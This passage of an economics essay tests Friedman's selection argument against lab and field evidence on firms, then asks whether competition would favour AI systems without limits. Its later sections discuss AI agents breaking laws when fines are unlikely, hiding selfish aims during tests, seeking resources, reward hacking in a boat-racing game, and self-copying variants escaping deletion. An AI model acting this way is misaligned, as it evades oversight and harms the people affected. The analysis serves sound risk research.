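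Other experiments suggest that imitation is part of the reason. In *Does information about competitors’ actions increase or decrease competition*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2000) told some participants what each rival had done and earned, and told others only the average output or price. The markets with more information were more competitive. Participants who saw only an average couldn't copy the most successful firm. A cartel investigator might expect the opposite result, because firms in a cartel often share detailed figures to catch anyone who cheats.

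The effect may not last. *From Imitation to Collusion*, by Daniel Friedman, Huck and colleagues, reports an experiment in which participants saw everyone's output and profit after each period but were not told how the two were related. With two or three firms, the price came close to marginal cost within 50 periods, which on its own would have been good support for Vega-Redondo. But the experiment ran for 1,200 periods, and participants who had at first been attracted to imitation learned to give it up and moved towards collusion. Two colluding quarries would sell 22.5 tonnes each and earn $1,012.

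These experiments test imitation rather than survival. Armstrong and Huck (2010), in *Behavioral Economics as Applied to Firms*, describe the typical design, in which the same group plays together period after period. Players who earn too little don't have to leave, and no newcomers arrive to undercut a cartel, so the results can't show whether selection would favour imitators or colluders.

The participants are also usually students, who make decisions in minutes for small stakes. Armstrong and Huck note that businesspeople have done neither better nor worse in such experiments, but they think the difference between students and chief executives probably matters more in studies of competition among a few firms than in studies of shopping or bargaining. A large advantage of the laboratory is that experimenters set the marginal cost themselves, so they can see whether a price is competitive.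 In real markets, researchers can rarely observe marginal cost, and often infer it from prices by assuming that firms maximize profit.

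## Evidence from factories, electricity markets and shops

Electricity is an exception because most of a power station's marginal cost is fuel. An economist who knows how much fuel the station burns and what that fuel costs can estimate marginal cost without assuming anything about the owner's behaviour, then work out the most profitable bid and compare it with the company's actual bid.

That comparison tests Friedman's conclusion directly. Other field studies bear on the premises he left unstated: some firms already behave as a maximizer would, they expand when they do well, firms that lose money leave, and firms keep behaving the same way long enough for selection to take effect.

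### Bidding for power in Texas

Texas opened an hourly electricity auction in 2001. Companies had already sold most of their power under contract, and used the auction to sell more or to buy back some of what they had promised. Each company submitted a schedule of how much it would supply at every price. Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding Strategic Bidding in Multi-Unit Auctions*, estimated the companies' marginal costs and calculated the schedule that would have earned each company the most, given its rivals' bids.

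The most profitable price satisfies

price − marginal cost = (sales − contracted sales) / (sales lost when the price rises by $1).

Contracted sales drop out because a higher auction price brings in no extra money for power the company has already sold.

Suppose a small company with no contracts has a marginal cost of $30 per megawatt-hour. It could sell 40 megawatt-hours an hour at a price of $30, and its sales fall by four megawatt-hours for every dollar it adds to the price. Its best price is $35, at which it sells 20 megawatt-hours and earns $100 an hour. If it charges $39, it sells four and earns $36.

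The companies with the most at stake bid close to the calculated optimum. Several smaller ones asked for such steep price increases that they missed profitable sales. Hortaçsu and Puller could not explain the smaller companies' bids by the cost of adjusting output, limits on the power lines or collusion.

A defender of the theory can reply that good bidding costs money. The small company in the example loses $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year if every hour is the same. A company ten times its size would lose $5.6 million. If a skilled trading desk costs $1 million a year, only the larger company should hire one. Hortaçsu and Puller also thought that the size of the stakes explained much of the difference. The small company may resemble Winter's flour mill, for which calculating cost more than it was worth.

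The large companies show that real firms can come close to the optimum even in a complicated market, but they are weaker evidence that selection brought them there. The two largest had been regulated monopolies before the market opened, so they didn't become large by bidding better than their rivals. The small companies could bid badly for years without closing, because the auction was a minor part of their business. Their bids moved closer to the optimum over time, which looks more like learning than selection.

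### One price in every shop

In *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains* (2019), DellaVigna and Gentzkow studied sales data from 73 American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains with more than 22,000 stores. Most chains charged nearly the same price for a product in all their stores, even though shoppers' incomes and sensitivity to prices vary a lot between neighbourhoods. They estimated demand at each store and calculated that the median chain gives up about $16 million of profit a year compared with charging the most profitable price at each one.

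A chain's prices can be much further from the optimum than its profit is. Suppose a chain pays $1 for a jar of coffee and has two stores, one where the elasticity of demand is 2 and one where it is 3. By the markup formula in the first section, the best price is $2 in the first store and $1.50 in the second. If both stores sell the same number of jars at the chain's best single price, that price is about $1.67. Charging it in both stores makes the price 17% too low in the first and 11% too high in the second, but leaves the chain's gross profit only 3.4% below the maximum.

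This makes the as-if claim less useful for predicting prices. An economist who expects shops to cut prices when the town's main employer closes will often be wrong if the shops belong to national chains. The theory is better at predicting how prices differ between chains. DellaVigna and Gentzkow found that average prices varied from chain to chain broadly as profit maximization implies.

Nearly every chain prices this way, so there are few chains with better pricing rules for selection to favour. Even if one chain switched to a better rule, its few percent of extra gross profit would not quickly bankrupt its rivals.

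People in the industry emphasized two explanations for uniform pricing to DellaVigna and Gentzkow. One was that charging different prices in different stores might damage a chain's image. If angry customers would cost the median chain more than $16 million a year, uniform pricing maximizes profit and the estimate has left out a cost. The other was that managers are slow to change, which is a failure to maximize. The sales data alone don't show how much of the $16 million each explanation accounts for.

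### Free advice for Indian textile mills

Getting a firm to try a profitable method makes it easier to show that the firm had overlooked it. In a trial reported in *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave free consulting to randomly chosen plants belonging to large Indian textile firms. The consultants recommended practices such as recording quality defects, tracking stocks of yarn and holding daily meetings about production. The control plants got only a short diagnosis of their problems.

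Productivity in the advised plants rose by 17% in the first year, and within three years their owners had opened more plants. According to the Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of such trials, defects fell by about a third, inventory fell by about a sixth and annual profit rose by about $325,000. The consultants said the advice would normally have cost a firm around $250,000. The extra profit would have covered that cost in about nine months.

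The sample had only 17 firms, all of which had agreed to take part. The researchers had no access to the firms' profit accounts, so they inferred the gain in profit from the improvements in quality, stocks and output. In Bloom and colleagues' 2010 draft, the productivity gain was only about 10%, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But even 10% is a lot for firms to have missed, and the cost of new equipment can't explain why they missed it, because the new practices needed little capital.

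The main reason seems to have been a lack of information, though J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomized trials, calls the evidence on this speculative in its summary *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*. Managers had often never heard of daily factory meetings or rules for controlling inventory. They knew about simpler practices, such as recording defects, but apparently doubted that these would raise profits.

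The mills could still be described as maximizing over the options they knew, but then, as Winter's objection implies, an economist would have to find out what a mill's managers know before predicting what it will do.

The trial also helps explain why competition had not already driven out the badly run mills. Bloom and colleagues point to limits on managers' time. Owners were reluctant to let anyone outside the family run a plant, and the number of men in the family predicted a firm's size better than its management quality did. A well-run firm owned by two brothers might therefore stay small however much money it made. The premise that successful firms use their profits to expand did not hold, which left room in the market for worse firms.

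Bloom and three colleagues returned to the mills nine years after the experiment. In *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020), they report that the advised plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but were still well ahead of the control plants. One of the most common reasons for dropping a practice was that managers had left. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had spread to other firms in the study.

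Plants that drop half their practices in nine years lose about 7% of those remaining each year. By the same calculation as for the flour mills that slipped into bad habits, a textile firm would have to outgrow its rivals by more than seven percentage points a year for growth alone to spread its practices. The comparison is rough, since plants probably dropped the least useful practices first. Still, imitation didn't make up the difference, even among textile mills in the same region.

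### Twice the output from the same inputs

The gaps between firms are large in rich countries too. Economists usually measure them by total factor productivity, which is output divided by a weighted combination of labour, capital and materials. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson 2010) compares plants within narrowly defined US manufacturing industries. Saw-blade manufacturing is an example of how narrow these industries are (Syverson 2012, *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences*). On average, the plant at the 90th percentile makes 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th from the same measured inputs. In China and India the average ratio is more than five.

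Suppose two saw-blade plants sell identical blades at the same price and pay the same for their inputs. If the more productive plant just breaks even, the less productive one gets back 52 cents for every dollar it spends. A plant losing that much could not last long, so either the two plants don't compete on equal terms, or the measured difference between them is too large.

Ready-mixed concrete is useful for testing whether competition matters because it sets too quickly to be trucked far, which keeps its markets local. In *Market Structure and Productivity* (2004), Syverson compared these markets across the United States. Where plants were close together and builders could easily switch between them, the least productive plants were more productive than those elsewhere, and productivity differed less between plants. Friedman's argument predicts this if weak plants lose money only when customers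 can buy elsewhere. The finding also means that selection can be strong in one city and weak in another within the same industry.

Measurement explains part of the remaining gap. A plant with better-trained workers will seem more productive if the researcher counts workers but ignores their training. Fox and Smeets found that in eight Danish industries, a firm at the 90th percentile of productivity was 3.27 times as productive as one at the 10th. The ratio fell, but only to 2.68, when they accounted for the quality of the firms' inputs, including their workers' education and experience.

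Adjustment costs can also create a gap. A plant that has just bought machines for an expected increase in orders will look unproductive until the orders arrive, even if buying early was the most profitable choice. Syverson notes that a common way of calculating productivity assumes there are no such costs. Random errors in the data have a similar effect, since they spread out the plants' figures and make a plant look good one year and mediocre the next.

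Correcting for prices makes the gap larger. Most datasets record a plant's revenue but not how many units it sold. In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency* (2008), Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson studied 11 products that are physically much the same from plant to plant, such as concrete, white bread and block ice, for which they could observe quantities and prices separately. The more efficient plants tended to charge less, so their revenue understated how efficient they were.

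Suppose one ice plant makes 100 blocks from a day's inputs and sells them for $9 each. Another makes only 80 from the same inputs but sells them for $12 each because it has no rival nearby. The second plant takes in $960 and the first $900. The second therefore has more money to survive on, and would look more efficient to anyone who saw only the revenue figures.

Foster and colleagues found that physical efficiency and strong demand both made a plant more likely to survive, and that differences in demand mattered more. This weakens the common inference that a firm that survives has good methods, though it doesn't contradict Friedman, whose argument was about returns, not efficiency. Foster and colleagues also found that young plants charged lower prices than established ones, so earlier studies based on revenue had underestimated how productive new plants were.

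### When efficient firms leave

Syverson describes the link between productivity and survival as nearly the same in every country, period and industry. The best-known exception is Japan. *Does the Natural Selection Mechanism Still Work in Severe Recessions?* (Nishimura, Nakajima and Kiyota, 2005) followed Japanese firms from 1994 to 1998 and found that efficient firms left the market during the banking crisis of 1996–97 while inefficient ones survived. This happened mainly among recent entrants. The paper concluded that selection malfunctions in severe recessions.

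Okada and Horioka (2007), in *A Comment on Nishimura, Nakajima, and Kiyota*, blamed the banks instead. Many banks kept lending to their weakest customers because they didn't want to admit that the old loans were bad. They called in loans to sounder firms to fund this lending and to meet new rules on bank capital. The best firms didn't need loans, so Okada and Horioka argued that firms in the middle suffered most. They offered no new data, but Peek and Rosengren had found in *Unnatural Selection* (2005) that Japanese firms in poor financial condition were more likely to get additional credit.

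Okada and Horioka describe this as natural selection still working effectively, only in a different direction. That is a fair use of the term in biology, where selection can favour both extremes of a population. But this kind of selection doesn't support Friedman's argument, which requires selection to favour the firms that behave most like maximizers. The episode fits his exception for firms that outsiders keep alive better, and it shows that the exception can cover a large part of an economy.

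Exit may also be a poor sign of failure. When Klein (2007) drew attention to the dispute in a blog post, *Economic Darwinism During Recessions*, a commenter pointed out that productive assets may leave an industry because they are worth more elsewhere, while the losers stay, and Klein agreed. Another commenter thought that four years of data was too short to judge a long-run process.

Later Japanese evidence suggests that a severe shock is not enough to reverse selection. *Natural Disaster and Natural Selection* covers more than 84,000 firms after the 2011 Tohoku earthquake. More efficient firms were less likely to go bankrupt, both inside and outside the affected areas.

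The most detailed recent study, Fukao, Kim and Kwon's *Sources of Productivity Growth by Firm Size* (2026), uses data on about 237,000 Japanese firms a year. Weighted by output, the firms that left the market between 2000 and 2019 were more productive than their industry's average in each of the four periods studied, including the years of growth. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found the same pattern in the late 1980s, so neither a recession nor the banking crisis can fully explain it.

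Fukao and colleagues also knew why many of the firms had disappeared. The estimates below give the average productivity of departing firms, adjusted for industry and year and, in some cases, for characteristics such as the firm's age and size.

| Reason for leaving | Productivity compared with surviving firms |
| --- | --- |
| Closure | about 6% lower |
| Bankruptcy | about 3% lower |
| Dissolution | 2% to 3% lower |
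| Merger | 6% to 8% higher |

Mergers explain roughly half of the puzzle. When a rival buys a firm, the firm disappears from the data, but its factories and staff may keep working, so its disappearance isn't a failure of selection in the usual sense. It is less clear whether its better methods also survive. Total factor productivity in the merged firms was slightly lower for several years, although output per worker rose, probably because the buyers invested in more equipment.

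The other firms that exited were, on average, less productive than the survivors, as Friedman would expect. But when firms are weighted by output, even those that went bankrupt or closed were more productive than average. Fukao and colleagues think a few large, productive firms account for this. Whether selection appears to have worked therefore depends on whether firms are counted equally or weighted by output.

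The average differences in productivity are also very small compared with the variation among survivors. If productivity followed a bell curve with the spread found in these data, a randomly chosen bankrupt firm would be less productive than a randomly chosen survivor only about 53% of the time, and a randomly chosen closed firm about 56% of the time. Errors in measuring productivity must explain some of why these figures are so close to 50%, but bankruptcy in Japan still seems to do a poor job of separating less productive firms from more productive ones.

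Japanese firms that left for reasons other than a merger were 2.6% less productive than survivors in their last year. Two years earlier there was no difference, and five or more years before leaving they had been about 1.6% more productive. If competition were removing firms with persistently bad rules, those firms should have been less productive than survivors for years. Instead, they seem to have been doing reasonably well until something went wrong. Customers may also desert a failing firm, which would make its low productivity at the end partly a result of the failure.

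### How fast selection works

In a survey, Bartelsman and Doms (2000) found that roughly half of productivity growth in developed economies came from entry, exit and shifts of resources between existing firms, and the rest came from improvements inside firms. Selection is therefore an important source of growth.

Suppose productivity in a US manufacturing industry rises by 2% a year and selection accounts for half of that. By Price's equation, the 1% contribution equals the covariance between firms' growth and their productivity. With Syverson's average gap and a bell-shaped spread of log productivity, the plant at the 90th percentile would have to grow about ten percentage points a year faster than the plant at the 10th. If the two started at equal size and this difference in growth lasted, the better plant would have 90% of their combined output in about 22 years.

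But the advantage doesn't last. Syverson reports that when economists predict a plant's productivity from its productivity a year earlier, they get coefficients of about 0.6 to 0.8. In other words, a plant typically loses between 20% and 40% of its lead each year. If the growth advantage fades at the same rate, the better plant stops gaining ground long before it takes over:

| Part of the lead that remains after a year | Better plant's eventual share of their output |
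| --- | --- |
| 60% | 56% |
| 80% | 62% |
| 95% | 88% |
| All of it | approaches 100% |

These shares are only illustrative. Errors in the data make leads look shorter than they are, so true persistence is probably above the reported range, and the table shows how much higher persistence would change the shares. But the calculation also attributes all of selection's contribution to differences in growth, although part of it comes from entry and exit. Whatever the exact shares, selection can move a lot of output towards better plants every year without any fixed group of plants taking over the industry.

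Fading leads can be consistent with treating firms as maximizers. If rivals catch up by learning better methods, the industry gets closer to the optimum without any firm closing. But a lead can also fade because the leader's managers leave and the plant loses know-how, as in the Indian mills. The coefficients alone don't distinguish between these causes.

The strength of selection also changes over time. In *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (2020), Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues found that American businesses' hiring has become less responsive to their productivity in recent decades, even though productivity differences between businesses have grown. A given productivity gap now shifts fewer workers from less productive businesses to more productive ones.

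Japan seems to have moved the other way. Fukao and colleagues found that before 2015, shifts in market share towards firms that were already more productive contributed almost nothing to growth. These shifts contributed substantially from 2015 to 2019, when firms whose productivity was rising also gained market share. But productivity within continuing firms fell over the same years. Reallocation can temporarily look more important when firms' own improvement stalls, so it is too early to say that selection in Japan has permanently strengthened. If the contribution of selection can change this much within a decade, economists need to measure it in the market they are studying before they rely on it.

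## The claim that competition will select AI systems that pursue goals without limits

Friedman argued that the firms that survive competition behave like profit maximizers. Some writers similarly predict that competition will favour the AI systems with the fewest limits on how they pursue their goals. The extreme case is unconstrained goal pursuit, in which a system accepts no limits except those that help it reach its goal.

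Suppose a haulage company lets an AI agent schedule its drivers. An agent with limits never breaks the legal rules on rest, while one without limits breaks them whenever the expected saving is larger than the expected fine. The two may behave identically for years, because the agent without limits also obeys the rules when the expected fine is larger than the saving.

### What the proponents claim

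*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes the most direct version of this claim. It uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three because companies will use many different systems, build new ones from old ones and copy whatever works. He also argues that competition will push companies to give their agents broader tasks and less supervision. He expects some less responsible companies to replace "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law", and agents with the weaker limit to generally do better because they have more options.

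Hendrycks concludes that the most successful agents will be selfish, meaning that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. This is not quite the same as pursuing a goal without limits, and Hendrycks says in an appendix that taking an objective to the extreme can make an AI less fit. His example is Nick Bostrom's hypothetical AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, which would do badly among rivals without such an obsession.

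Omohundro (2008) argues in *The basic AI drives* that goal-seeking systems of any design will try to improve themselves and to behave more like the rational agents of economic theory, unless someone explicitly counteracts these tendencies. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, gives competition only a small role in this process. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste money driving in circles, and rivals can exploit such inconsistency. But markets and evolution penalise only the mistakes that competitors are exploiting now. A self-improving AI could instead look for all its weaknesses and fix any that are worth the effort. Omohundro's view of what competition can do is closer to Alchian's than to Friedman's. In his account, the dangerous behaviour comes from the system's own reasoning, since more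 resources help with almost any goal.

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes a scenario in which minds run on computers and can copy themselves almost instantly. One group spends part of its resources on humour, art, friendship and the like, while another puts everything into multiplying and gradually takes over. Bostrom says this is not a prediction, and sees no strong reason for or against assuming that evolution would go this way. The first group could lose without dying out. If the two groups start equally rich and grow at 3% and 5% a year, the first is 19 times richer after a century, but its share of the total has fallen from half to about 13%. Bostrom considers even this a disaster, because the other group uses up resources that could have gone to something worthwhile.

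In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make an argument about institutions that doesn't assume any AI seeks power. They expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose out to firms that hand decisions to AI. They also argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work, and that this dependence weakens as AI does more of the work.

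### The argument in steps

None of these texts argues for every step from competition to unconstrained goal pursuit. The full argument needs something like six premises:

1. Some AI systems pursue their goals without limits.
2. Their copies and successors do the same.
3. Having no limits makes a system more profitable, or helps it spread in some other way.
4. Systems with this advantage become more common, and the others become rarer.
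5. Conditions stay the same for long enough.
6. Outside money doesn't keep the other systems going.

Lewontin's conditions cover the second premise and parts of the first and fourth, but not the third. If the conditions hold, some trait will spread, though it could just as well be obedience as unlimited pursuit of goals.

### What competition selects

Friedman's argument was about firms. With AI, competition might select a model (the trained system), a product built on it, or the company that makes or uses it.

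In Hendrycks's story, the users set the limits on what the AI does. Suppose two haulage companies rent the same model. One tells it never to break the rules on drivers' rest, and the other tells it only to avoid getting caught breaking them. If the second company grows faster, competition has favoured that company's policy, but both companies still use the same model.

Buyers who choose a model also get any limits built into it. Suppose a model's limits cost its users 2% of their revenue, but it does 10% more work than its rivals for the same price. It will probably outcompete them, and its limits will spread with it, like the poor output rule of the flour mill that happened to be on a river. Choosing one model out of eight supplies at most three bits of selection, which are shared among accuracy, speed, price, manners and limits.

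Kulveit and colleagues' claim is about the company, and it assumes only that delegating to AI is profitable. That is easier to believe than that removing the AI's limits is profitable. A company can let an agent do all its scheduling and still forbid it to break the rules on rest. It may even delegate more to an agent whose limits it trusts, because it can spend less on checking.

### Whether limits cost money

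Hendrycks's point about options is correct for an agent that always judges them well. Suppose skipping a required rest stop saves $400 and the fine is $30,000. If the police catch one lorry in 100, the expected fine is $300, and the unconstrained agent gains an average of $100 a trip by skipping the stop. If they catch one in 50, the expected fine is $600, so the unconstrained agent obeys the rules and earns the same as an agent that always obeys them. But an unconstrained agent that believes the odds are one in 100 when they are one in 50 will skip the stop and lose an average of $200 a trip.

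Extra options can also hurt an agent if other people know about them. If customers will pay $150 more per trip for a driver who has definitely slept, the limit is worth more than the $100 it costs. This works only if customers can check, just as an owner's commitment to a manager's pay scheme worked only if the rival could see it. Omohundro mentions a similar exception in his talk and credits it to Carl Shulman. A system might add a desire to retaliate to its goals and show this to others so they leave it alone.

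Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, also questions how often an AI would benefit from conflict. An AI that might defeat humanity, but can't be confident of winning, has to compare the expected results of fighting and cooperating. A lower chance of winning makes cooperation more attractive, so even an unconstrained system may cooperate, at least until its chance of winning improves.

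In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich use aviation to show that competition need not make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete partly on safety, and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Regulation also made flying safer, so aviation's record does not isolate the effect of competition. Hendrycks notes that deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% in 20 years, but adds that regulators learned from fatal accidents, and that learning this way may be too dangerous with AI.

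Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has a much wider range of uses than aircraft and that its makers understand it less well. The second difference seems important for judging how much of a competitive disadvantage it is to limit how an AI system pursues its goals. Everybody can see when a plane crashes, but a customer who gets a cheap delivery can't see whether the AI agent found a better route or made the driver go without sleep.

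### When buyers can't see inside the machine

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Ely and Szentes model this problem formally. In their economy, machines use electricity to make consumer goods and new machines. A firm chooses how much electricity to give each machine, but the machine's software determines how its output is divided between goods and new machines. In the efficient economy, each machine builds exactly one replacement, and people consume the rest of its output. Occasionally, a small software error produces a machine that builds slightly more than one replacement.

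If everyone could read the software perfectly, machines with a fault that helps them reproduce would sell for less, firms would use them less, and the machines would eventually disappear. But if buyers see only a noisy measure of what a machine produces, they can rarely distinguish a slightly faulty machine from a good one. As the fault gets smaller, its advantage in reproduction shrinks in proportion, but the market's penalty for it shrinks much faster.

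To illustrate, suppose a machine that builds 1 + *e* replacements gains *e* in growth and loses 5*e*² through lower prices:

| Extra machines built | Gain in growth | Market penalty | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 30% | 45% | Disappears |
| 10% | 10% | 5% | Spreads |
| 1% | 1% | 0.05% | Spreads |

The market eliminates large faults, but a series of small ones can survive. For the same reason, the flour mills suffered almost no penalty for small errors.

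Ely and Szentes prove that if the measure is imperfect, the only stable outcome is one in which machines build only machines and people consume nothing. Every firm in the model maximizes profit throughout. This is the best theoretical case that competition could fail to contain AI, but it depends on the machines controlling how many successors they build. If a machine's owner could cap the number at one, the fault would give the machine no advantage. The model also doesn't produce unconstrained goal pursuit in the ordinary sense, because a machine can win without any ambitions if a number in its software is too high.

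### Whether the unconstrained system exists, and whether it would win

Competition can't select an AI system that pursues goals without limits unless someone has already built one. Hendrycks gives a good reason to expect some limits to weaken, since careless companies will loosen them, but weaker limits are different from none. Omohundro's self-improving system might pursue goals without limits, but self-improvement would then have produced that trait before competition began.

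Deception raises a similar difficulty. Hendrycks suggests that a selfish agent could recognize when developers are testing it, behave well during the tests and act selfishly after release. Boudry and Friederich reply that an agent hiding its selfish aims must already have them, so deception doesn't show where those aims came from. It can still explain why developers fail to remove them.

Pursuing a goal can also hinder an AI's spread. An AI that runs a business and wants paperclips must eventually spend money on them. Suppose two such businesses both earn 10% a year. If one spends 1% of its capital on paperclips every year and the other reinvests everything, the second will be about two and a half times as large after a century. Dutta and Radner's profit maximizers similarly paid out money that could have kept them in business.

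A patient AI could put off making paperclips until it had no rivals left, and Omohundro's argument about resources suggests that it would. But selection then favours patience rather than any particular goal. An AI that plans to spend everything on paperclips in a hundred years has no advantage over one that plans to spend everything on hospitals then. It also has no advantage over a patient AI with limits, unless the limits cost money in the meantime.

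### Whether conditions last

Nelson's doubts about selection when technology changes rapidly apply to AI as much as to any industry. Hendrycks answers that selection depends on the number of generations, not years, and that AI systems could go through many generations very quickly.

This helps only if the conditions that matter stay the same over those generations. Customers, courts and regulators still react in weeks or years. A rule that earned money before a court case may lose money after it, however many copies the system made in between. Progress may also be uneven. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, such as Kulveit and colleagues', and identifies uninterrupted technological progress as their shared assumption.

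Speed also doesn't help competition test how agents behave in situations that almost never come up. Scheduling a million deliveries doesn't test what an agent would do if it could take over the company's bank account, just as good harvests didn't test a mill's plan for a bad one. Agents that would take over the account earn the same as agents that wouldn't, so competition favours neither. This undermines both the prediction that unconstrained systems will win and the hope that the market will weed them out.

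### Who pays while the test is running

Friedman made an exception for firms that outsiders keep in business, and AI developers can raise large amounts of outside money. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised billions of dollars from investors and ran at a loss for years while it grew.

In Winter's early models, a firm that made a loss shrank, but Anthropic expanded while making losses, so current profit alone doesn't decide which developers survive. Even a well-managed developer may make losses, because it may have to pay for computing long before it earns anything from it.

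Investors do some of the selecting, as in Blume and Easley's second version of the argument, so whether limits help a developer depends partly on what investors believe about those limits. An investor who fears lawsuits may prefer a developer that limits its models strictly, while one who thinks the fastest company will win everything may prefer looser limits. Kulveit and colleagues expect investors to favour businesses built around AI because these can expand more cheaply than businesses that depend on people. That prediction concerns how much work AI will do and leaves open how strictly its owners will limit it.

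Outside money probably delays market selection rather than preventing it, because investors eventually want a return. The delay can still matter a great deal if the technology, the customers and the law have all changed by the time it ends.

### Domesticated or feral

Boudry and Friederich mainly object that AI development looks more like breeding than like natural selection in the wild. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard AI systems are domesticated, since their developers decide what to build and release. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and copying itself. Dogs meet all of Lewontin's conditions too, yet breeders have made many of them meek and obedient by not letting aggressive ones reproduce.

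Hendrycks had anticipated this objection. He argues that competition largely determines which AI systems people choose to build, so the appendix treats nearly all industrial AI development as natural selection. Boudry and Friederich accept that both processes fit Lewontin's definition, but object that Hendrycks uses this broad definition to show that selection will happen and then predicts selfishness from what happens when nobody is choosing.

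That criticism seems right. Selection need not produce selfish AI systems if they are domesticated, but whether buyers want systems with limits is still an open question. Breeders under competitive pressure supply what buyers want, and some buyers want fighting dogs. Boudry and Friederich say that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", and give the example of an army that selects the most lethal systems. Similarly, a haulage company that wants an agent to bend the rules can look for one that does.

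The dispute continued in 2026. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that AI systems capable of genuine Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Boudry welcomed the distinction as much the same as his and Friederich's, and argued that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. He also replied in the journal that had published the warning, under the title "Domesticated, not feral: Why evolvable AI is not yet a Darwinian threat", according to *Is evolvable AI a threat?* on the blog prior probability.

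The proponents' best point is that any imperfect attempt to control AI reproduction will select for traits that help systems escape, as TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* summarizes it. Suppose security teams delete 90% of unauthorized copies of a system each week, and each surviving copy leaves five the next week. A hundred copies become 50, then 25, and soon there are none. But if a variant survives 30% of the time, a hundred copies become 150, then 225. Control has to stop the variant that is best at escaping, and how well it stops the average variant doesn't matter much.

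This still requires a source of such variants. Boudry and Friederich point out that most computer viruses spread without varying, so they don't evolve. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that reproduced on their own and really competed for resources would be very dangerous, but they dispute that a competitive market would produce such systems.

### Where AI systems may fit the theory better than firms do

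Many of the weaknesses in Friedman's argument come from facts about firms, and some of those facts don't apply to software. The proponents could therefore accept nearly everything Winter wrote and still argue that selection will be stronger for AI than for firms.

| What selection needs | Firms | AI systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traits that last | Plants typically lose 20% to 40% of a productivity lead each year | A copied model is identical to the original, though developers may soon replace both |
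| Growth after success | Owners of Indian mills hesitated to trust managers from outside the family | A new copy needs only hardware and its owner's permission |
| Imitators who learn the rule | Rivals usually see only what a firm does | Anyone who can copy the software gets the rule itself |
| Someone who tries the winning behaviour | Managers have to think of it | Training can stumble on it |

Exact copying is a large advantage, since copying errors of 1% a year were enough to hold the maximizing flour mills to half their industry. Bostrom thinks that advanced technology could make copying errors negligible, in which case even a tiny advantage could make a system dominant. But exact copying preserves goals with limits as faithfully as goals without them. It also removes a source of variation, so new types would have to come mainly from designers, training or systems that change themselves.

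Imitation improves only if the imitator can get the software. A developer that trains a new model on the answers of a rival's model may learn what the rival's model does without learning the rule behind it, like the miller who watched a successful mill make ten tonnes a day.

Fast turnover could matter even more. A variant that starts as one copy in a thousand and spreads 1% faster than the rest in each generation needs about 700 generations to reach half the population. That takes about 700 years at one generation a year and about 29 days at one an hour. Hendrycks imagines AI systems changing themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour.

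A market can't select among new products every hour, because customers need time to notice a difference and profits take even longer to reflect it. If a thousand versions of a product come and go in a week, something faster than the market must be selecting among them, most likely an automatic test that a developer has written. The result then depends on how well the test measures what the developer wants.

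Deliberate optimization helps the proponents most here. Hendrycks describes an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game in which hitting targets earned points. It circled, hitting the same three targets, instead of finishing the race. It crashed into other boats and caught fire, but scored higher than agents that followed the course. Nobody had to design that strategy or bring it in from outside. Friedman needed some firms to behave like maximizers already, and Winter's bakeries had to wait for someone to find a recipe, but training is a search for whatever scores best. If a limit lowers the score, training may produce a way around it.

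Proponents of this claim have a better case than Friedman on copying, speed and the supply of new behaviour, but a weaker one on whether limits cost money, because that depends on customers, laws and tests that people can change. Better copying and faster turnover help any profitable trait spread, including a useful limit. Bad tests are a separate danger, because they can produce unconstrained behaviour even if the developer has no competitors.

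### Systems with limits can still do harm

Even if competition doesn't select AI systems that pursue goals without limits, the systems it does select may still be unsafe. The firms that survive in Schaffer's model don't maximize profit, and they survive by hurting their rivals more than they hurt themselves. An AI system could also outcompete its rivals by harming everyone else.

An AI system could also harm people without spite. Kulveit and colleagues describe AI systems outbidding people for land, energy and raw materials. Suppose a company's agent can earn $300 from a megawatt-hour of electricity and a household can afford to pay only $100. When electricity is scarce, the company gets it and the household goes without, even if the agent is honest, obeys every law and works only set hours.

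## Experiments on competition and selection in AI systems

Training and markets can both make a trait more common among AI systems. During training, a developer's software scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In a market, customers choose between finished products, and companies whose products succeed expand. Either process can occur without the other, since a model can learn to cheat in training when its developer has no competitors, and customers can abandon a model that cheats without anyone retraining it.

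Price's equation can describe both market selection and AI training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to training to track "hitchhikers", traits that become more common even though the score doesn't target them. The riverside flour mill's poor output rule was a hitchhiker in a market, where it spread because the mill had cheap power.

### Training models to win over an audience

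In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether rewarding a model for winning customers, voters or readers makes it less honest. Small versions of two open models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles.

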